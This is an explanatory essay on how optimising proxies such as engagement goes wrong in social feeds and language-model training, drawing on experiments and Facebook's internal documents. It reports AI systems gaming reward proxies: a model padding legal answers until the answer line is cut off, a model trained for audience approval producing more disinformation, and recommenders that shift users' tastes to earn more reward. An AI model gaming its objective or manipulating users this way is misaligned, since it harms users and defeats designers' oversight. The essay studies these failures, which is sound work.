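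A proxy's correlation with the real objective in past data does not guarantee that maximising the proxy will serve that objective. Return visits are the usual proxy, but *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots, warns that a record of who returned within six hours doesn't distinguish users who came back because the assistant was useful from those who came back because it wasn't. *PROXIMA* (2026) points out that a good overall correlation can also hide groups of users for whom the proxy gives the wrong signal.

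### Measuring the decline

To avoid the cost of asking people, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model's scores as the measure of an answer's true value. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

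The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d × (α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. The score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and is back to zero at d = α ÷ β, so going twice as far as the best distance wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. Regressional failure with bell-curve errors cannot explain a fall, so something worse must have been happening as well.

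Maximising an imperfect proxy does not always make the true outcome worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every output too high by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks the outputs perfectly, even though every score is wrong.

In a more recent experiment, *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They used a proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correct answers. The average proxy score rose from about −0.5 to +1.7 during training, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50 per cent to 7.2 per cent.

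Nearly all of that fall came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90 to 10.9 per cent. Each response was limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the proxy kept rewarding length beyond that. The responses grew until they hit the limit, which cut off the last line, where the answer belonged.

This looks a lot like the situation in Theorem 1. The answer line was an omitted attribute that competed with the measured ones for limited space, and optimisation pushed it close to its minimum. The evidence comes from only one model and a deliberately crude proxy. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or had run out of room. A test with a higher limit would settle this.

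### Changing the proxy and limiting the impact

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to limit the system's impact so that it leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy also values the attributes it includes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. In the example, diversity stays at 6 and well-being at 7. This leaves 15 of the 100 units for revenue and quality, which settle at about 2.74 each, and the feed is worth 18.5. This remedy is safe but achieves only a quarter of the possible gain. It also requires the system to leave well-being unchanged, which the designers omitted because they had trouble measuring it.

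The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the designers look at the state of the feed and either choose a new proxy or switch the system off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because a system that destroys well-being to gain a penny of revenue has still raised its proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which lowers the attributes the proxy omits only as far as it must to raise the ones the proxy includes. They prove that small enough steps always raise true value if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity.

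At the start of the example, those attributes are revenue and quality, so the company's proxy is right. It becomes wrong only after the feed passes (5, 5, 5, 5). The designers have to notice when that happens, and the system has to move slowly enough for them to change the proxy and must not interfere when they do. But they don't need a well-being score for each post, as they would to include well-being in the ranking formula. An occasional survey might be enough to detect a drop in well-being.

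Combining the remedies works best. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the others constant. From (2, 3, 6, 7), the first step brings revenue and well-being to 5.24 each, for a total of 19.5. The second brings quality and diversity to 4.74 each, raising the total to 19.97. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state if U is concave and C is convex, which roughly means that marginal returns don't increase and marginal costs don't fall. But the process needs the assumptions of both remedies, and its first step already requires well-being in the proxy.

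### How much a safe objective has to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that for very capable systems, avoiding these repairs by learning what people want in advance would take a prohibitive amount of information. They consider an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed proxy based only on outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold. The threshold lies between the value of acting with no information, which they take to be useless but harmless, and the much lower value of competently maximising an arbitrary objective.

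To stay above the threshold, they prove, the proxy must contain at least

D ÷ p bits of information about the true preferences.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The further the threshold is above the value of maximising an arbitrary objective, the larger D is. Most of the safe outcomes the designer identifies will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

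Whether this is impractical depends on the numbers. With p at one in a million, a threshold of 0.5 and an arbitrary objective worth about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits. A yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit, so reaching the minimum would take at least 2.3 million answers, which a large platform could collect. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

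The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer one from another. This is a very strong assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues relax it by allowing groups of outcomes to have the same value, and argue that the requirement is still very large. Their agent is also far more capable than a system that ranks posts, so the theorem is not evidence that feeds are heading for catastrophe.

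They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' law. For any amount of information above zero, there is some proxy and some moderate level of optimisation that does better than acting with no information (provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in value). In practice, designers moderate optimisation by stopping early or by penalising departures from an original policy. However, *CHASE* (2026) cites earlier work on settings in which the penalty does not prevent severe failures.

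How far it is worth going depends on how much data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the designers allow. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has nothing to offer except the risk of doing harm. In tests with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain fitted the square root of log M closely. If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40 per cent. The tests used language models and a gold model in place of people, but the result is awkward for feeds, which have far fewer survey answers than clicks to learn from.

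### Paying workers for what an employer can measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem with workers who divide their effort between tasks when their employer can measure only some of those tasks. A bonus for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. If an unmeasured task is essential, the employer may do best to pay no bonus, even if it can measure the other tasks accurately.

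Suppose a teacher is willing to work ten hours in total, divided between preparing pupils for tests and encouraging their curiosity. The value to the school is the number of hours spent on one task multiplied by the number spent on the other. On a flat salary, she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she spends five hours on each task, as the head asks, and the value is 25. If the school adds even a small bonus for test scores, she spends all ten hours on test preparation and the value falls to 0.

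A teacher on a flat salary still teaches, but a ranking system without a reward has no basis for ranking one post above another, so a company can't copy the flat salary directly. The closest equivalent is weak optimisation, such as starting from a chronological feed and allowing only limited departures from it.

Holmström and Milgrom also considered giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one employee and those that are hard to measure to another. A platform could similarly reserve every fifth slot for posts that editors choose without using the engagement score.

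## How users and publishers change in response to the objective

A feed's objective can change both what people do and what they value, just as a bonus for test scores changes how a teacher spends her hours and may, after a few years, change what she thinks teaching is for. Playing Go doesn't change what counts as a win, but a ranking score depends on what people post and how others respond, and both can change once the score determines whose posts get seen. Publishers may make different posts, readers may acquire different tastes, and some people may adopt the score as their own goal.

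### Thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave his product managers a new goal. They had been trying to show users relevant content, and he now wanted them to encourage more contact between friends and relatives. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for well-being than interacting with people, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Hagey and Horwitz based on internal documents, describes another, less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

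Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and kept score with a point system.

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

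The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had gone down.

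In the autumn Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have been worth 480,000 likes before any multipliers. BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding readers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

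BuzzFeed had its own reasons to object, since its traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of the year, but political parties described the same pressure. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

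These are adversarial cases of Goodhart's law, and an ordinary A/B test is bad at finding them. If Facebook tries a new formula on 1 per cent of users, publishers have little reason to change what they write, so the test measures how the formula ranks the old posts. If Facebook launches the formula and keeps 1 per cent of users on the old one, publishers write for the other 99 per cent, and both groups' feeds are drawn from the same angrier posts. Either way, comparing the groups misses most of the change in what people publish.

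### Repairs and Facebook's defence

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, where they found far more misinformation and violent content than elsewhere. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Facebook reduced this part for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed that this curbed false content. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to a memo about the meeting, he would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though MSI had started as a way to measure healthier use of Facebook.

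Facebook also corrected the weight it gave the angry-face emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), an article in The Washington Post, reported that the emoji at first counted for five likes, as did the other reactions. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts attracting it were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, without the feared drop in engagement.

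Facebook's public defence was that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before social media, so a ranking change could not be their source. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for the world's divisions, but the narrower claim in the memos was that the change rewarded outrage and that publishers noticed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing that claim when he said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that Facebook had a team to find and limit the damage.

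It is hard to say how much of the anger the formula caused. Parties that attack their opponents have a motive to blame an algorithm for it. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook announced the change. The better evidence is that publishers and parties in several countries independently told the company they had altered their posts, and that its researchers believed them.

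### Writing for a simulated audience

The Spanish parties knew what they were doing, but selection can make posts worse even when nobody intends it. In the social media experiment from *Moloch's Bargain*, a language model wrote competing posts about a news article. Another model, playing 20 personas, chose between them, and the researchers trained the first model on the posts that most personas preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict what the personas thought of each post.

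The paper's headline result for this version is a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, but both numbers sound bigger than the changes they describe. The trained model beat the untrained one in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would be a tie. The share of its posts that a checking model flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or about three more posts in every hundred. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post said 80.

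Both figures come from Qwen3-8B. The other model, Llama-3.1-8B, also became more popular with the simulated audience, winning 52.4 per cent of comparisons, but its disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Posts can evidently become more popular without becoming less accurate. In the election experiment, though, disinformation rose by roughly a quarter for both models.

The researchers checked the simulated audience against real people only for sales pitches, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases. It is unknown whether real readers would prefer the trained models' social media posts.

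### Users who are easier to predict

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by making its users easier to predict, as well as by learning more about them. For example, it might drive away people with unusual tastes or strengthen an interest it already serves well.

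Changing people takes time, so a system that optimizes only for the next click gains nothing by doing it. An engineer might conclude that such a system is safe. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea with a game in which a program cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds a full point to the next. A program that learns only from the current round's points should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

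They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once, regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, and varies their settings. Many of the programs now learned to cooperate, although each copy still learned only from the current round. A copy that had cooperated in the previous round collected the extra point in the current one, so it scored higher and was more likely to survive. Selection therefore favoured cooperation even though its benefit came a round later.

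The next experiment used a toy news service. Interest in a topic rises whenever an article about it appears at the top, and readers who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Readers therefore change under any recommender, and the experiment measured how much. With population-based training, the system's predictions improved faster than with ordinary training, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so tests on a weak recommender could miss a problem that a stronger one would have.

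A company that tries several ranking rules and keeps the one with the best engagement after a month is also selecting among systems. It could end up with the rule that changes users in the ways that most increase engagement, even if nobody designed that rule to optimize for anything beyond the next click. Krueger and colleagues propose moving each copy to a different environment at every step, so that it cannot benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

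### What planning adds

Systems that plan ahead have a direct incentive to change users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever is convenient, given what they expect the feed to offer. In the simulation, users with certain tastes also chose less randomly, which let a system get more engagement from them. The paper compared three systems, scoring the items users chose by the users' current tastes, the tastes they started with, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

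| System | Current tastes (engagement) | Initial tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planning system got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting users' tastes towards things that were easy to provide. Judged by the tastes users started with, what they then chose had slightly negative value. A manager who saw only the engagement figures would pick the planning system.

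The penalised system does much better in the other two columns, but its engagement is 30 per cent below that of the unpenalised planner. The paper describes this loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising might consider it large. The penalty also requires an estimate of how users would have changed under a different feed. The researchers trained a model on records of past choices to estimate this, and it was accurate enough to rank the planning systems correctly.

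The setting was chosen so that a planner would have something to gain from manipulation, so the results show that the incentive exists, but not how strong it is on a real platform. YouTube's REINFORCE system counted rewards over a few hours, so it could gain much less from slow changes in users' tastes than a system that planned over months.

### Which Bob should the system serve?

Suppose a feed does change someone, and he is happy with the result. Whether it has served him well depends on which of his preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first one costs the system 100 points, because Bob still dislikes it, but each later one earns 100. Counting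 inaction as zero, the total after H steps is

−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2).

The total is positive from the third step on, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning recommenders work much like this, because a click records what the user wants at the moment of clicking. They also prove a more general result for a user who has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the first after leaving it. If she can yield a higher average reward after the change than she ever could before it, any system that maximises reward over a long enough period will change her.

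Shortening the planning period isn't a reliable fix, because a system that considers only the next click doesn't account for the trust it later loses to clickbait. This was one reason YouTube tried planning further ahead.

The paper compares eight standards that a designer might use to judge a system's behaviour when preferences change. Each has a serious drawback.

| Standard | Drawback |
|---|---|
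| Preferences at each moment | Rewards converting Bob, given three steps or more |
| Preferences at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in one step |
| Preferences at the start | If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, rewards keeping him one |
| Preferences he would have had without the system | Gives up on helping him change for the better, and can still reward influence |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
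| The next step only | Allows clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| No worse than inaction by any preferences Bob could have | For Bob, permits only inaction |

Whether the original Bob is the one to listen to may depend on facts that the formal model leaves out. The same numbers would fit a boy who hates piano practice until a teacher gets him through the first lesson, and few people would side with the original boy, even if they side with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story can reverse our judgement while the mathematics stays the same. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help their friends in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

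### Seven weeks on X

A field experiment on X in the summer of 2023 provides evidence that a real feed can change people's views. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

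Switching on X's algorithmic feed made people use X more and moved some of their opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. They also gave higher priority to issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. Across all the questions on policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For people who switched the algorithm off, the shift was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

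People in both groups identified with the same party as before, and the experiment had no detectable effect on their affective polarization (dislike of the opposing party's supporters) or satisfaction with life. The changes in opinion seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

The accounts that people follow help to explain why switching the algorithm off made so little difference. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and less than half as many by news organisations. People who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feed, because that feed consists of posts from followed accounts. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological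 setting. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw posts from many of them.

However, nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two groups were different people, and those who had chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated on average. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on characteristics like these, but they acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in ways they couldn't observe, such as a desire for control. The findings on what feeds contained at the end of the experiment come from only 599 people. We also can't tell from the experiment why the algorithm favoured conservative posts, which might have drawn more engagement or benefited from some other feature of the system.

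Even with these reservations, the experiment weakens the argument that ranked feeds do not affect political attitudes. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election replaced people's ranked feeds with chronological ones and found no effect on those attitudes. But its participants had already been using the ranked feeds, and they kept any accounts they had followed because of them. A platform that tests for long-term effects by turning its algorithm off for a few weeks can make the same mistake, because the algorithm has already influenced both of the groups being compared.

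### Playing for likes

Bob's tastes changed, but he still judged posts by whether he liked them. People can also start judging by the platform's numbers. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits to count their steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily targets. Nguyen suspects they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than opera.

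Value capture, as Nguyen calls it, happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and that version comes to dominate her practical reasoning. His examples include step counts, university rankings and likes on Twitter. He objects that a captured person stops adjusting her values in light of her own experience and takes them "off the rack".

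Nguyen's *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* explains the appeal of Twitter's metrics by comparing them with points in a game. Ordinary goals are vague and conflict with each other, and progress towards them is hard to judge. In a game, the designer sets the goal and points measure how well players have done. Players find this clarity a relief, and it is mostly harmless because they drop the goal when the game ends. Twitter brings the same clarity to conversation through counts of likes, retweets and followers, but the conversation is part of people's real lives. Someone who joined to understand an issue or make friends may end up trying to go viral, and every other user is pulled towards the same few numbers.

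Nguyen argues that points increase motivation by narrowing the goal, not simply by making a dull activity more enjoyable, as advocates of gamification claim. Disney put its hotel workers' speed on leaderboards, which raised both productivity and injuries. The workers called the system the "electronic whip" and said it motivated them even though they hated it.

Nguyen argues that the number of likes on Twitter is a limited measure of how well a tweet serves its readers' values, even if each reader presses the button for her own reasons, such as truth, kindness or wit. The button records a first impression. Readers who already agree with a tweet like it at once, while few people return weeks later to like one that slowly changed their minds. The total also counts how many people approved of a tweet but doesn't measure how much it meant to them. He compares it with the film site Rotten Tomatoes,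 which reports the percentage of reviews that are positive, so a film that every critic finds slightly above average scores 100 per cent.

This reply shows that likes are an incomplete measure, but it doesn't establish how many people are captured. Nguyen claims only that Twitter invites users to adopt its goals, and his evidence is mainly examples. Presumably many people enjoy getting likes but still talk about whatever interests them. Others wanted popularity before they joined, and for them the numbers mainly change what popularity means.

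Where value capture does happen, it makes a bad objective harder to notice. BuzzFeed's staff knew that the posts Facebook rewarded were bad, so Peretti could complain about the difference between a good post and a successful one. A writer who has come to define a good post as one that gets many comments would not see that difference. If Facebook surveyed her, she would say that its ranking rewarded good work.

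## Effects on society that individual behaviour does not record

Even a survey that measured exactly how good the feed is for each user, in her own considered judgement, would not record what her feed does to other people. Economists call such an effect an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the choice that caused it. The usual example is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Neither the factory nor its customers pay for the washing to be done again, so the price of the factory's goods does not include that cost.

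A feed can have several kinds of externalities. Someone who spends a month reading about the worst behaviour of the other party's supporters may enjoy it but come to trust her colleagues less, which harms them as well as her. Residents of a town benefit when their neighbours know what the council has decided, but each loses little by swapping council news for comedy. A feed can also affect people who don't use the platform. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking online hate speech to violence against minorities and finding that reducing the supply of hateful content can reduce hate crimes offline. The company has no clicks or survey answers from victims who never used the app.

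### A town with two feeds

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, everyone uses the same app. Feed A is full of quarrels and worth 10 points to its reader, while feed B is calmer and worth 8. But each person who reads feed A makes the town a little less trusting, which takes 0.005 points from every resident, including that reader.

| | She has feed A | She has feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else has A | 5 | 3.005 |
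| Everyone else has B | 9.995 | 8 |

If she chooses A, she gains 2 points and the town loses 5, but her share of that loss is only 0.005. She is therefore almost 2 points better off with A, whatever the others have. The same is true for everyone, so they all prefer A and end up with 5 points each. If they all had B, they would have 8 points each.

An ordinary A/B test would not reveal the problem, even with the perfect survey. If the company gives feed B to ten residents, they score 3.05 and the other 990 score 5.05. Feed B looks 2 points worse, so a manager would drop it, although giving it to everyone would have raised every score by 3 points. The survey answers include the loss of trust, but the loss is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when the company compares them.

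These numbers are invented, and if each person on feed A took less than 0.002 points from every resident, the town would be better off with A. Whether real feeds resemble the example depends on how much ranking affects goods such as trust. Most experiments on this question have measured affective polarization. Participants rate each party's supporters on a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers use either the rating of the other side or the gap between the two ratings.

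### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with independent academics on experiments with consenting users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced people's ranked feeds with chronological ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). Another experiment minimised reshared posts. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed users fewer posts from sources that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*).

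None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a report on a later experiment. But people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, a commentary in Nature, concluded that the results show the limits of changing feeds to depolarize people.

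The simplest explanation is that seeing different posts for a few months does little to change political attitudes that people have held for years. Another is that these changes were too blunt. A chronological feed with less abuse but more untrustworthy content could push attitudes in opposite directions. The ranked feeds may also have already affected people's attitudes, as the seven-week experiment on X suggests.

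*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) adds an objection that also applies to the town. The participants' friends kept their ranked feeds. When a friend reshared a post the algorithm had shown her, it could appear in a participant's chronological feed, so the algorithm still affected some of what he saw. The standard analysis assumes that one person's result does not depend on what other people receive, and when this kind of sharing breaks that assumption, the measured effect shrinks towards zero. The paper also objects to drawing conclusions about society from effects on individuals. In the town, ten residents who switch to feed B still live among 990 who have feed A, so their results may not show what would happen if everyone switched.

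These objections explain how the studies could have missed a real effect, but they aren't evidence that there was one. The null results count against the idea that a platform could quickly make its users less hostile just by turning its algorithm off.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange participants' "For You" feeds on X before they appeared on the screen, which didn't require X's permission. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. Such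 posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw at the start.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans took part for ten days. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and a parallel one inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

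| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, which supports the finding. Participants were also probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74 per cent noticed no change in their experience of X. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2.11-degree effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be negligible or almost twice as large as estimated. The effects on emotions did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

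Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much people used X or how often they liked and reposted. However, participants whose feeds moved hostile posts down liked 4.15 per cent of posts, against 4.96 per cent in the control group, and their repost rate was also lower. A larger study might find that less hostility reduces engagement on X.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which Stray and colleagues reported in March 2026, was larger and much longer. It tested five rankers, programs that reorder, replace or add posts, on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Three came from a competition judged by academics, and the organisers chose the other two. A browser extension again altered the feeds. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.

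The table shows each ranker's effect on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations (SD), and on minutes of use per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
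| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties should find valuable | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news outlets | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

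Stray and colleagues found that polarization fell by 0.027 SD for all five rankers together. Their index combines thermometer ratings with questions about having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. People seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and about equally cooler towards their own. The researchers compare the 1.5 degrees with the 2.11 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure covers only feelings about the other party.

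All five estimates are negative, but they are not independent, because each ranker was compared with the same control group. A chance rise in polarization among the controls would make every ranker appear to reduce it. The study also had ten primary outcomes, and with ten independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 40 per cent. The polarization result is easier to believe because Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar one with a different sample.

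The published overall changes in use are −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. These figures are almost identical to those for the two Uprank Bridging rankers alone, so they probably don't describe all five rankers. A simple average of the five rows above is −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. Diverse Approval reduced time spent on X by half a minute a day.

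Participants averaged only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X in the browsers the researchers could observe, so the published changes, though less than half a minute a day, amount to a loss of about 7 per cent on Facebook and a gain of about 11 per cent on X. For comparison, YouTube was pleased with a gain of 0.85 per cent in watch time. The title of the lead researcher's summary of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, fits the X result much better than the Facebook one. The gain on X shows that a platform's own ranking need not be the best available even for keeping people on the site. The team doesn't know why X differed.

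Participants' experiences got slightly worse. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. The combined index fell by 0.038 SD, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which lowered it by 0.068 and 0.064 SD. Add News had the largest estimated benefit for polarization but also worsened users' experience the most. Political news may be unpleasant to read, and these two rankers also added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker reduced polarization almost as much as Add News without significantly worsening users' experience.

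The rankers had no significant overall effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. News knowledge didn't improve either, even for people who received Add News, though the test had only five headlines, some of them altered to be false. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

### Filtering out toxic posts

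In a University of Warwick working paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that hiding hostile posts made users feel worse. Their browser extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a classifier predicted that at least a third of people would call them toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Over six weeks, toxic content fell from 7.75 per cent of what people saw to 0.05 per cent.

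Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD relative to the control group, or 0.7 points on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.0 point on a 27-point depression scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale was 31 per cent at the start and rose by 12 percentage points relative to the control group. Hiding a similar amount of content at random for part of the control group had no effect on symptoms, so the shorter feed did not cause the increase.

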